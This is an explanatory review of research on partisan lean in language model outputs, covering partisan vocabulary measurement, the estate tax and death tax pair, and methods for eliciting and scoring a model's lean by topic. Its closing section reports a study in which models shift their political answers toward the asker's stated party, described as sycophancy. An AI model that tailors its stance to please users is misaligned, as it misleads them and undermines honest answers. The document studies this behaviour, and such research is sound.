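# Partisan bias in language model outputs across political topics

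## What partisan bias is and why it may differ between topics

A large language model shows partisan bias when its answers are closer to one political party's positions than to the other's. Much of the research covers the two American parties, and it often finds that models are closer to the Democrats. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave survey questions to 43 models built in the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, and found that most leaned left or centre-left. But the bias varies by topic. For example, a model can side firmly with one party on environmental policy and hardly take a side on crime. One proposed explanation is that the parties use different words for the same thing on some topics, and a model that has learned from their speeches and articles may reproduce the associations of those words.

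The American federal estate tax is a standard example. It is a tax on the transfer of property at death, according to the IRS's *Estate Tax Returns Filed for Wealthy Decedents, Filing Years 2015–2024* (2026). It applies only to estates above a threshold, and the IRS lists a basic exclusion of $15 million for people who die in 2026. Conservative opponents of the tax coined the name "death tax". Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, counted both names in the record of Congress for 2005. Republicans used "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Republicans therefore accounted for about nine in ten uses of "death tax". They chose the phrase on purpose. One of their senior staffers recalled having to train members to use it, on the reasoning that an "estate" tax sounds like a problem for the rich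 and a "death" tax sounds like a problem for everybody.

Suppose one user asks a language model whether Congress should repeal the estate tax, and another asks whether Congress should repeal the death tax, which is another name for the same tax. If the model opposes repealing the "estate tax" but supports repealing the "death tax", the name changed its answer. If it gives both users the same answer, any lean it has on this tax must come from something other than the name in the question.

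Human respondents barely react to whether the tax is called the "estate tax" or the "death tax". In 2002, the National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters, randomly assigned half its sample to each name. Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008) reports that 72 percent favoured repealing the "estate tax" and 75 percent favoured repealing the "death tax". A phrase can therefore strongly indicate the speaker's party but have little effect on the listener's opinion. A language model could well react differently, since it learned both phrases from the text around them.

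### Lean, stance, topic and vocabulary

A stance is the position for or against a policy that an output expresses, such as "Congress should keep the estate tax." An output that lists arguments on both sides may not express a stance. A topic is a policy area on which the parties hold positions, such as immigration, gun control or taxation. Researchers' lists of topics differ. Peng and colleagues put climate change among the less polarized topics, while *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) includes climate policy among ten contentious ones.

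Partisan lean is how much closer a model's output on a topic sits to one party's positions than to the other's. The term doesn't imply that either party is right. Peng and colleagues similarly define political bias descriptively, as measurable and systematic tendencies in output. Because lean can differ between topics, a single score for the whole model can hide it. For example, a model that sided with the Democrats on immigration and equally strongly with the Republicans on taxes would come out neutral on a single left-right scale, which is one reason Peng and colleagues object to such scales.

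Partisan vocabulary consists of the words and phrases that one party's speakers use much more than the other's. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) extracted two-word phrases with a strong party contrast from speeches in Congress. The Democratic phrases include "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican ones include "balanced budgets", "southern border" and "illegal immigrants". Most of these show what a party likes to talk about. A Republican who wants to discuss the minimum wage has no other name for it. "Illegal immigrants" is different, because speakers on the other side have their own expression, "undocumented migrants", for roughly the same people. Two such expressions form a contested term pair, as do "estate tax" and "death tax". Only contested pairs let a researcher change the partisan wording of a question while keeping the policy the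 same. Differences in wording also matter a good deal in actual speech. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) measure how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. They attribute the recent growth of party differences in Congress more to wording within topics than to the choice of topics.

Several other things are called political bias, including factual errors and sentiment towards politicians, and a model can have any of them without a partisan lean. If a model says the 2026 estate tax exclusion is $5 million, it has made a factual error, whichever party the error helps. It could instead give the correct figure and still take the Republican side by arguing for repeal. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) tested how positively or negatively models read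 sentences about politicians of different alignments. Its most consistent result was a negative bias towards far-right politicians. A model with that bias could still recommend conservative tax policy.

Partisan bias also differs from distance from the average voter. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compare ChatGPT with the average American and find that their values are misaligned. This comparison is legitimate, but it can give a different result from a comparison with the parties. In the 2002 survey, nearly three quarters of respondents wanted to abolish the estate tax, so a model that agreed with them would have matched majority opinion while leaning Republican.

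Political psychologists use "partisan bias" to mean people's tendency to judge information in favour of their own party. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) adopt this definition in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, but their experiment varied the political lean of a chatbot. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss unfamiliar policies and a city budget with versions of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's side, often against their own party. The instructed lean was much stronger than any a model shows by default, so the experiment shows that a chatbot's lean can influence users, but not how much a default lean does.

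### How a model learns to predict text, and what comes after

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect a very large body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This process lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection.

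A language model can learn to associate words with political parties without being given party labels, because knowing a writer's politics helps predict the next word. For example, if people who write "death tax" tend to go on to write "repeal" and "family farms", a model will predict better if it raises the probability of those words after "death tax". These associations extend well beyond political writing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave two models posts from the debating site Debate.org and from Reddit, and asked for each author's party. From Debate.org posts about religion alone, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.742 (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would score 0.5 here), almost as high as its 0.750 from posts about politics. It was less accurate on posts about sports, music and fashion. Topics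 thus differ in how much they reveal about a writer's party, and models learn these differences.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text and has no particular disposition to answer questions. Given "Should Congress repeal the estate tax?", it may produce an answer or more questions, as if the text were a questionnaire. In post-training, developers train the model to answer, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on preferences. People or other models judge pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer the judges prefer. Often they do this through a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers as the judges would. Post-training can therefore change a model's politics if the judges prefer one side's answers, or if the developers teach the model to decline or to balance its answers on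 topics they consider sensitive.

### Why the lean might vary by topic

Four explanations are in play, and more than one of them may hold.

According to the vocabulary explanation, models lean most on topics where the parties' words differ most, because the words in a question carry one party's associations. This explanation is incomplete. A divided vocabulary should make a model easy to push in both directions, but a lean in one direction requires a further condition, such as the ordinary or official wording matching one party's. For example, the IRS and Democrats both use the term "estate tax", so anyone who asks about the tax by its official name is also using the Democrats' wording. On a topic where official usage matched Republican usage, the same mechanism would push the model the other way.

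Another possibility is that the training text contains more argument for one side on some topics than on others, whatever words the writers use. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the stances of several models on eight policy issues, including successive versions of OLMo 3 from the base model through the stages of post-training. The OLMo 3 versions all leaned in the same direction and differed only in strength. The models generally favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, opposed restrictive migration policy, and showed hardly any preference on law and order. Base models give weak signals, and the OLMo 3 base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues. Still, a lean that exists before post-training must come from the prediction stage. The result does not show whether the lean comes from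 the quantity of opinion in the text or from the vocabulary, because the same text supplies both.

Post-training might also create or enlarge differences between topics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that nearly all the reward models it examined scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The gap depended on the topic, and left-leaning statements scored higher on topics including climate, energy and labor unions. Since developers use reward models to decide which answers to reinforce, this uneven preference could pass into the finished model. Peng and colleagues also suspect post-training, because neither a model's size nor the openness of its code predicted its politics well. This argument by elimination does not rule out the training text as a cause.

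The remaining explanation is that facts favour one party's claims on some topics. Republican politicians dispute human-caused climate change more often than Democratic ones do, so a model that reports the science correctly will agree more often with Democrats. In the reward-model study, some models learned to score true statements above false ones from data that the researchers had tried to clear of politics, and these "truthful" models also leaned left. But the lean also appeared on labor unions, where the dispute is largely about whose interests should count, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have kept political associations from the prediction stage. Facts also seldom settle a policy question, since a person can accept everything climate scientists have found and still oppose a carbon tax.

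### Word statistics or meaning

These explanations differ in how much they require of the model. To connect "death tax" with repeal, it need only have registered which words occur together. To side with whichever party has the better-supported claims, it needs some representation of what the claims are. The statistics-only account holds that a model's political output reflects which words occur together and nothing more. The meaning account holds that a model also represents what a political position says, apart from the words used for it. (Whether sufficiently rich statistics about text would amount to meaning is a question for philosophers; the statistics-only account is testable because it limits the model to associations between words.)

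If the statistics-only account is right, a model should respond more strongly to partisan wording on topics where the parties' vocabularies differ more, and it should lean more on those topics wherever common usage favours one side. It should show almost no lean on a topic that both parties discuss in the same words, because there is no partisan wording to produce one. If the meaning account is right, the model could still lean strongly on such a topic, provided that the training text or post-training favoured one position. A correlation between divided vocabulary and lean would fit the statistics-only account but could not establish it, because topics with divided vocabularies will tend to have divided opinions as well. Parties have most reason to coin rival names where they disagree most.

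The statistics-only account predicts that if the wording changes but the content doesn't, the model's stance will move towards the party whose term appears in the question. The simple form of the meaning account predicts that the stance will stay the same. These predictions are difficult to test because few terms differ only in their politics. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on biased news, lists "estate tax" and "death tax" as expressions with the same denotation and different connotations. "Death tax" suggests that everyone who dies will owe it, which is false because of the $15 million exclusion. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also warn that the paired terms in their own experiment are not always strictly equivalent. A model that represents meaning might respond to what a term suggests, as a person might, or infer the user's politics from the term and adapt its answer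 to suit them. A shift in stance after a change of term therefore fits the statistics-only account but doesn't rule out that the model represents meaning.

The opposite test changes a statement's content but keeps nearly all of its words. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) inserted "not" into statements such as one that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. This leaves almost every word association intact, so a model that had only those associations should give much the same answer to both versions, while a model that represents the position should reverse its answer. Huang and colleagues tested four fairly small models on negations, on opposites and on rewrites that kept the meaning, such as a change from active to passive. For each type of rewrite, at most 27 percent of the pairs violated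 the expected relation between the two answers. That figure covers only pairs in which the model took a clear side both times, and some of the models were clear in only about half of their answers. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the models register only which words appear together.

The same experiment partly conflicts with the meaning account. Rewrites that kept the meaning and most of the words still shifted the smallest Gemma model's agreement by 0.6 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with more than two points when the policy changed. The passive voice isn't associated with either party, so these shifts reflect a general sensitivity to wording rather than partisan association. To show partisan association, a test that swaps "estate tax" for "death tax" must therefore find an effect that is either larger than these shifts or consistently in the direction of the party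 associated with the term.

Both accounts can be partly right. A model may represent repeal of the estate tax as a position and give answers that oppose repeal under either name for the tax, but less firmly when the question calls it a "death tax". Word associations may also explain more of the bias in some models or on some topics than in others.

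## Measuring how strongly a topic's vocabulary divides by party

Testing the vocabulary explanation requires measuring each topic's vocabulary partisanship, which is how well the words people use on the topic reveal their party. Researchers collect text from people whose party they know, sort it by topic, count the phrases each party uses, and turn the counts into a score. They then have to correct the score, because a small sample of speech makes the parties look more different than they are.

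### From speeches to phrase counts

Congressional speeches are the usual source because they are published and every speaker's party is known. Gentzkow and colleagues used the record of congressional debates from 1873 to 2016. They removed very common words and procedural phrases, reduced the remaining words to their stems (so "taxes" and "taxed" count as the same word), and counted every two-word phrase. After they dropped rare phrases, 508,352 distinct phrases remained, which 7,732 speakers had used 287 million times in total.

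They then defined 22 topics by hand, including taxes, immigration and defense. For each topic, they took keywords from phrases that already looked partisan, added others of their own, and included every reasonably common phrase that contained any of these keywords. Anyone can check such a list, but because the keywords came partly from partisan phrases, the method could make a topic's vocabulary look more divided than it is.

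The alternative is a topic model, an algorithm that groups words which tend to appear in the same documents. He, Mokhberian and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Polarized Topics Using Partisanship-aware Contextualized Topic Embeddings*, ran one on 66,368 American news articles from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. It produced 39 topics, and they discarded nine on subjects such as sport and recipes. A topic model needs no keywords, but its topics may not match any policy question a researcher wants to ask.

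Without the sorting, a phrase could look partisan only because one party talks more about its subject. If Republicans gave more speeches on defense, "air force" would look Republican even if Democrats used it just as often whenever they discussed defense.

### The probability of guessing a speaker's party

Gentzkow and colleagues define partisanship using an imaginary observer who knows how often each party uses each phrase. The observer starts by giving each party a probability of one half, then hears a speaker say a single phrase. Partisanship is the average probability that the observer then gives to the speaker's true party.

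For any phrase, let *qR* be its share of all the phrases Republicans say and *qD* its share of all the phrases Democrats say. After hearing the phrase, the observer believes that the speaker is a Republican with probability *ρ* = *qR* / (*qR* + *qD*). Partisanship adds up over all phrases:

π = ½ Σ *qR* · *ρ* + ½ Σ *qD* · (1 − *ρ*)

The first half covers the case in which the speaker is a Republican, and the second half the case in which the speaker is a Democrat. As an invented example, suppose that the vocabulary consists of only two phrases:

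| | "estate tax" | "death tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' share (*qD*) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Republicans' share (*qR*) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Belief that the speaker is a Republican (*ρ*) | 0.31 | 0.86 |

A Republican speaker says "estate tax" 40 percent of the time and "death tax" 60 percent of the time. The observer assigns a 31 percent probability to the speaker being Republican after hearing "estate tax", and 86 percent after hearing "death tax". The average probability assigned to the correct party is 0.40 × 0.31 + 0.60 × 0.86, or about 0.64. The calculation for a Democratic speaker also gives 0.64, so the partisanship of this vocabulary is 0.64. A value of 0.5 would mean that the words carry no information about party, and a value of 1 would mean that they always reveal it.

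This is lower than the share of guesses a sensible observer would get right. Someone who always guessed "Democrat" after "estate tax" and "Republican" after "death tax" would be right 75 percent of the time in this example. The measure is stricter because it also accounts for how unsure the observer remains. The formula gives about 0.77 when applied to the real counts of the two names in Congress in 2005.

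To score a single topic, Gentzkow and colleagues apply the formula to that topic's phrases alone. This assumes that if some phrases were unavailable, speakers would use all the others in the same proportions as before. They call this assumption restrictive. A senator who could not say "death tax", for example, would probably say "estate tax" instead, which would increase that phrase's share relative to the others.

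### Why small samples exaggerate the difference

Suppose the two parties speak in exactly the same way, and a phrase appears only once in a transcript. Whoever said it belonged to one party, so the estimated *ρ* for that phrase is either 0 or 1, and the phrase counts as a perfect signal of party in the formula. With half a million phrases, many will be that rare. The estimated difference between the parties is therefore too high, even when their speech doesn't differ.

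Gentzkow and colleagues showed how serious the problem is by randomly assigning parties to speakers and repeating the calculation. The true value was then 0.5 in every year, but the uncorrected estimate was far from it. The error also changed over time with the amount of recorded speech. Anyone relying on the uncorrected figures would conclude that language was much more partisan in the distant past than it is today. Dropping rare phrases didn't remove the error, which was still substantial after the researchers had excluded 99 percent of the vocabulary.

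One of the two corrections is a "leave-out" estimate. To score what a speaker says, it calculates *ρ* from everyone else's speech, so a person's verbal habits can't serve as evidence of their own party. Phrases that only one person uses drop out. When parties were assigned at random, this estimate stayed close to 0.5.

The preferred correction is a statistical model in which each phrase has a general popularity and a party effect. Estimation penalizes every nonzero party effect, so an effect remains only if the data support it well. The model also accounts for each speaker's state, region, gender and chamber. Without that, an expression common in the South could be mistaken for a Republican one because many Southern members are Republicans.

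Without the correction, comparisons between topics would tend to rank rarely discussed topics as the most divided, because the error grows as the amount of speech shrinks.

### How the parties' language in Congress came apart

After the correction, the parties' language looks similar for more than a century and then diverges quickly. The researchers illustrate this with a one-minute speech, which contains about 33 phrases once common words are removed. In 1873–75, an observer who heard such a speech would on average have assigned a 54 percent probability to the speaker's true party. That figure was still only 57 percent in 1989–90, but it reached 73 percent by 2007–09. The divergence began around the 1994 election, when Republican consultants were using focus groups to find wording that appealed to voters.

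Most of this rise came from wording within topics. Gentzkow and colleagues calculated that an observer would learn far more about a speaker's party from the choice of phrase within a topic than from the topic alone. Partisan differences in vocabulary increased most for immigration, crime and religion, with large increases also for taxes, environmental policy and minorities. The vocabulary of alcohol was fairly partisan during Prohibition but no longer is. More discussion in Congress does not necessarily make a topic partisan, since the world wars greatly increased talk of defense without dividing its vocabulary by party.

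This supports the idea that topics differ in how partisan their vocabulary is, but a topic can score high and still offer few pairs of competing terms to swap in a question. In 2007 and 2008, for example, the most Republican phrases on energy included "American energy" and "outer continental shelf", while Democrats talked about "oil companies". Republicans were talking about where to drill and Democrats about who profits, rather than using different terms for the same thing.

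The scores also depend on a small number of phrases. The recent rise is concentrated in a highly partisan minority, with little change even at the 99th percentile. Phrases can switch sides, too. "Minimum wage" was among the ten most Republican phrases in 1987–88 but later became Democratic. Chicago Booth's *How to Talk Like a Democrat (or a Republican)*, an account of an earlier version of the research, shows "estate tax" leaning Republican from the 1970s until about 2000. A vocabulary score is therefore valid for a particular period, but a language model learns from text written over many years.

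### Simpler ways to rank phrases

Many studies need only a list of partisan phrases, which is easier to produce than a score for a whole topic. Gentzkow and Shapiro ranked phrases from 2005 by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which compares how often each party used a phrase with how often we would expect if both parties used it at the same rate. The statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so it grows with the number of uses, and a common phrase with a modest party gap can outrank a rarer phrase that only one party uses.

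Cruder statistics do worse, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) found in *Fightin' Words* when they tried several on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's raw word counts from the other's made "the" and "of" look Republican, because Republicans had spoken more. Comparing each word's share of a party's speech brought out a real difference, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women. But "to" still dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one, since chance differences in share are largest for the most common words. Deleting common words beforehand is a poor remedy because it removes "her", which almost certainly has political content in a debate on abortion, and moves "Senate" up the list, though that word is merely frequent.

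Monroe and colleagues recommend methods that pull uncertain estimates towards zero. The best known is log-odds with a prior. The odds of a phrase are its count divided by the count of everything else the party said. The method adds a small number α to each party's count of the phrase, as if both parties had already used it a little, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two parties' odds. Dividing this difference by its standard error gives a z-score. The standard error is approximately √(1/(*yR* + α) + 1/(*yD* + α)), where *yR* and *yD* are the two parties' counts of the phrase.

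Suppose that each party speaks 100,000 phrases and that α is 1. If Republicans use a phrase three times and Democrats never use it, the difference in log-odds without the prior would be infinite, and the phrase would rank as the most partisan. With the prior, its z-score is about 1.2. A phrase that Republicans use 300 times and Democrats use 150 times has a z-score of about 6.9. *Distinguishing words*, the documentation for the text-analysis program topica, treats scores beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant, so only the more common phrase counts as significantly partisan.

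These statistics identify which phrases divide the parties. Unlike the Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy measure, they don't show how much a topic's vocabulary as a whole reveals about a speaker's party. Adding up the z-scores of a topic's phrases would make topics with more text look more divided.

### What happens to phrase lists outside Congress

A phrase that indicates a speaker's party in Congress may not do so elsewhere. When Gentzkow and Shapiro used their list of phrases to place newspapers on a scale between the parties, they had to leave out the *Chicago Defender*, a historically Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that score came from one phrase, "African American". In Congress the phrase strongly predicts liberal views, but in the *Defender* it presumably described many of the people in the news.

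Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, tested a list of partisan phrases from Congress on American television news. They chose the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases in Congress, keeping only phrases that also appeared at least 20 times in their news transcripts. They trained a regression model to predict how conservatively members of Congress vote from how often they use these phrases. For members left out of the training data, the predictions correlated with the real voting scores at *r* = 0.849, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they applied the model to 250 news segments of about 800 words each, its predictions correlated at only 0.225 with the liberal-to-conservative ratings given by three research assistants.

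Dutta and colleagues also used the Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy method with television's own vocabulary, measuring how easily a listener could distinguish each Fox News, MSNBC or CNN segment from the output of the broadcast networks. On the 224 segments where this was possible, the result correlated with the human ratings at 0.819, so counting words was not the main problem. GPT-4o, which read and rated the same segments, reached 0.928.

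The two word-based results are not perfectly comparable. A segment of 800 words will contain few of the 1,000 congressional phrases, so some of the failure may come from the short texts rather than the change of source. A comparison between stations can also pick up presenters' names and other nonpolitical marks of the station. He and colleagues deleted the names of several outlets from their articles to avoid this problem. Still, the gap between 0.225 and 0.819 is too large to ignore, and anyone who applies congressional phrases to a language model's output risks the same failure.

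The ranking of topics may also differ between sources. Crime was one of the three topics whose vocabulary became more partisan by the largest amount in Congress, but Dutta and colleagues found it among the least partisan topics on television, well below abortion, climate change and immigration. This comparison is rough because the television figures rely on GPT-4o's ratings of slant, and the congressional finding is about growth in partisanship rather than its level. Still, it is a reason to check whether a result about topics depends on the source of the vocabulary scores.

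Phrase counts also fail to capture context, so "climate change" counts the same in a warning as in a dismissal. He et al. therefore trained a language model to tell liberal from conservative articles, and measured how much its representations of a topic's keywords differed between the two sides' news. Their method was better than the alternatives they tried at finding the topics that human annotators considered polarized. But sensitivity to context is a drawback when testing the vocabulary explanation, because the score reflects what the two sides say as well as the words they choose. If it matched a model's lean across topics, nobody could tell whether wording or content was responsible. Phrase counts separate the two better, though not completely, as the energy example shows.

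### How well language models guess a writer's party

Another way to measure how much a topic reveals is to replace the imaginary observer with a real language model that reads whole texts. Lee and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. On Debate.org, 3,511 users identified as Republicans or Democrats, and the site sorted their debates into 23 categories. On Reddit, the researchers picked about 2,000 users whose comments had been well received in either a conservative or a Democratic community. They collected these users' comments from other communities and had GPT-4o sort those communities into the same 23 categories.

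Each model read one text at a time, predicted the writer's party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took the majority prediction from the texts where the model was most confident about each user. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's F1 scores were about 0.75 for politics and religion, and its scores for science (0.698) and health (0.687) were not far below. On Reddit, its score for politics was 0.829.

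The order of the categories was fairly stable across models and websites. The two models' category scores correlated at 0.758 on Debate.org and 0.837 on Reddit, and GPT-4o's scores on the two sites correlated at 0.673. How much a category reveals therefore seems to depend mostly on what people write in it, and less on the model or website. Categories revealed more when their debate titles were closer in meaning to those in politics (a correlation of 0.617) and when more of their users also debated politics (0.631).

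Lee and colleagues also looked for the words that made GPT-4o confident. Some were openly political, such as "tax" in economics and "climate" in science, but others were not, such as "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music. Democrats on Reddit used "Taylor Swift" far more than Republicans did, so counting phrases would also have identified it. But both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often on Debate.org, and GPT-4o was still confident about texts that contained them. For such words *ρ* is close to one half, so they would add almost nothing to a measure based on single phrases. The researchers conclude that the models use the context in which a word appears.

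That rules out an explanation based on how often each party uses single words, but not one based on combinations of words. The confidence for "abortion" is an average over every text that contains the word, and many of those texts will also contain expressions such as "unborn child" or "reproductive rights". A comparison with a simpler classifier, which Lee and colleagues trained on word frequencies, helps a little. On individual Debate.org arguments outside politics, the classifier scored 0.612 and GPT-4o scored 0.619, which was not significantly better. On political arguments, the classifier scored 0.623 and GPT-4o scored 0.711, so GPT-4o used information in political text that the classifier missed. It may have followed the arguments, or it may have learned many more associations between words because it was trained on vastly more text.

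## Eliciting and scoring a model's lean on each topic

To compare vocabulary with lean, researchers also need a lean score for each topic. They ask the model questions about the topic, decide which side each answer takes, and average the results. For example, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) rates each answer from 1 (entirely on one side) to 5 (entirely on the other), then subtracts 3 from the average, so the lean runs from −2 to +2. Every choice in this process can change the score, and by more on some topics than on others.

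### Choosing the questions

Most researchers borrow questionnaires written for people. A common one is the Political Compass Test, a website that uses 62 statements to place a person on an economic and a social axis. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, point out that these questionnaires typically have only 20 to 65 statements. Dividing them among eight or ten topics leaves only a handful per topic, so a topic's score can land far from zero by chance. The Political Compass Test has this problem even with two axes. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out its scoring rule and found that 18 statements determine the economic score and 43 the social score. If a model answered at random, its economic score would vary 1.6 times as much as its social score.

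A model will also look more partisan on a topic if the researcher picks the topic's most divisive questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of Democratic and Republican respondents. The models were closer to the Democrats on 57 to 63 percent of all the questions, but on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. Where the parties barely differ, a model is nearly as likely to be closer to one as to the other.

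A set of statements can also be one-sided. Some models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so if most statements on a topic express one party's view, these models will seem to lean towards that party. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test. European voting questionnaires can have the opposite imbalance. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) simulated a model that agreed with every statement in questionnaires from seven countries, and this model matched left-wing and centrist parties more often than right-wing ones. The remedy is to use equal numbers of statements in each direction, or to weight them so that both directions count equally.

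Even a question meant to be neutral can suggest an answer. Chalkidis asked GPT 5.4 mini for information about several topics using two sets of prompts. One set inserted a fixed phrase, such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", into templates. Another model wrote the other set to resemble real users' questions. On climate change, the lean towards urgent action was 1.63 with the templates and 0.39 with the other set. On immigration, the lean was almost exactly zero with both, so the gap between the two topics was about four times as large with the templates. Chalkidis thinks the model treated the climate phrase as implying that the problem is serious.

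In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) found a still larger effect of the instrument in Switzerland. Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Nine leading models also voted on 48 real national referendums after reading the government's short summary of each, and Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. One model refused almost every time, which left eight. On Smartvote, these eight agreed most with left-wing parties and tended to agree less with parties further right. The rank correlation between a party's position and the models' agreement with it averaged −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. On the referendums, the correlation averaged +0.34, and five of the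 eight models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte.

Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but become cautious when a specific bill has costs. A model that often votes no will also look less left-wing, because left-wing parties usually recommend change. Grok voted no on 94 percent of the referendums and Mistral on 83 percent, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Smartvote and the referendums also differ in format, since Smartvote has four answer options and the referendums had two. Some Smartvote questions are already quite specific, such as one about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Chen and colleagues tested models on thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and still found them centrist or left-leaning. Their models were mostly smaller and older, so the two results don't strictly contradict each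 other. If a study uses general principles for immigration and specific bills for taxation, any difference between the topics may come from the type of question.

### Multiple choice or free text

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of a fixed set of answers, such as "support" or "oppose". Researchers can then compare its answers directly with those of people who took the same survey, without having to interpret free-form text. But the model must take a side even on topics where it would normally present both, and a faint preference counts as much as a firm one.

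Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used both forced-choice and free-text questions. When they had 41 models answer 46 survey questions with a single word, every model scored on the Democratic side. They also collected free-text answers to 883 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. Depending on the model, 64 to 81 percent of these answers were ones that at least two of three judges rated neutral. The two sets of questions were different, so the format may not explain the whole contrast, but a forced choice would have hidden that neutrality.

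Free text doesn't always make a model look more moderate. Debevc and colleagues had Qwen models reason and write an answer before choosing an option on the Political Compass Test. The models scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian, on the test's scale from −10 to +10, than when they chose immediately, although this comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model. The task also matters, because a model that writes an essay against immigration at a user's request is following an instruction, and the essay reveals little about the model's own lean.

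### Varying and repeating the prompt

A single wording can produce a misleading score, so Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other features for each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision. On average the larger models were left-wing and libertarian, but the scores varied with the test design, and changing only the language often shifted them by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

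Option order can distort scores far more. In the test's standard order, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end, whatever the statements said. The base version of Mistral Nemo showed this behaviour, and Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop it because it chose "support" every time that option came first and "oppose" every time the order was reversed.

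Averaging over reversed orders cancels this error, but then a model that ignores the questions scores about zero and looks centrist. The smallest Gemma model scored near zero, yet it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on nearly four fifths of the statements. Half of its answers were left-libertarian, the share expected by chance, compared with about 70 percent for the largest Gemma model. Researchers therefore need to check the individual answers before they call a topic neutral.

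Repeating a question usually adds less information than rewording it. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their questions, the models mostly chose the same option each time. Ceron and colleagues gave models 239 policy statements with six different instructions. GPT-3.5 took the same side under all six on 83 percent of the statements, but the smallest Llama 2 model did so on only 36 percent. The researchers also tested paraphrases, negations and reversed options, drew 30 answers to each prompt, and kept only the statements that passed every test. They flagged topics with fewer than six such statements, because a score near zero on those topics might only mean that little evidence was left.

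*IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests, which makes about 2.5 million prompts. This measures a model's lean on each issue very precisely. But if a topic contains only three issues, thousands of prompts about them still reveal little about the model's lean on the rest of the topic.

### The person the model thinks is asking

A prompt can also affect the answer by indicating who wrote it. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most and two shorter questionnaires. They asked each question with no introduction and again after a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. The full experiment, which included other introductions, produced 30,990 responses.

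When the prompt did not describe the asker, the six models' answers were closer to those of Democratic respondents than Republican ones on 70 to 77 percent of the Pew questions. This fell to 14 to 43 percent when the asker was described as a conservative Republican, and rose to 85 to 93 percent for a progressive Democrat. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's respondents, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. Some of this asymmetry is unavoidable, since answers already close to the Democrats' can't move much closer.

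Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default lean is partly sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the 30 most divisive questions, they asked the models which answer the asker hoped for. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the progressive asker and 19 percent for the conservative one. In 94 percent of their descriptions of the unidentified asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar.

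The experiment shows clearly that telling a model the asker's party can reverse its answers, but it is weaker evidence about the default lean. The models rated the unidentified asker 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers to the right less than a tenth as far as introducing them as a conservative Republican did. A model may also label an answer as the one the asker wants because it rates that answer as correct. The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, and the researchers accept that this probably explains part of the shift.

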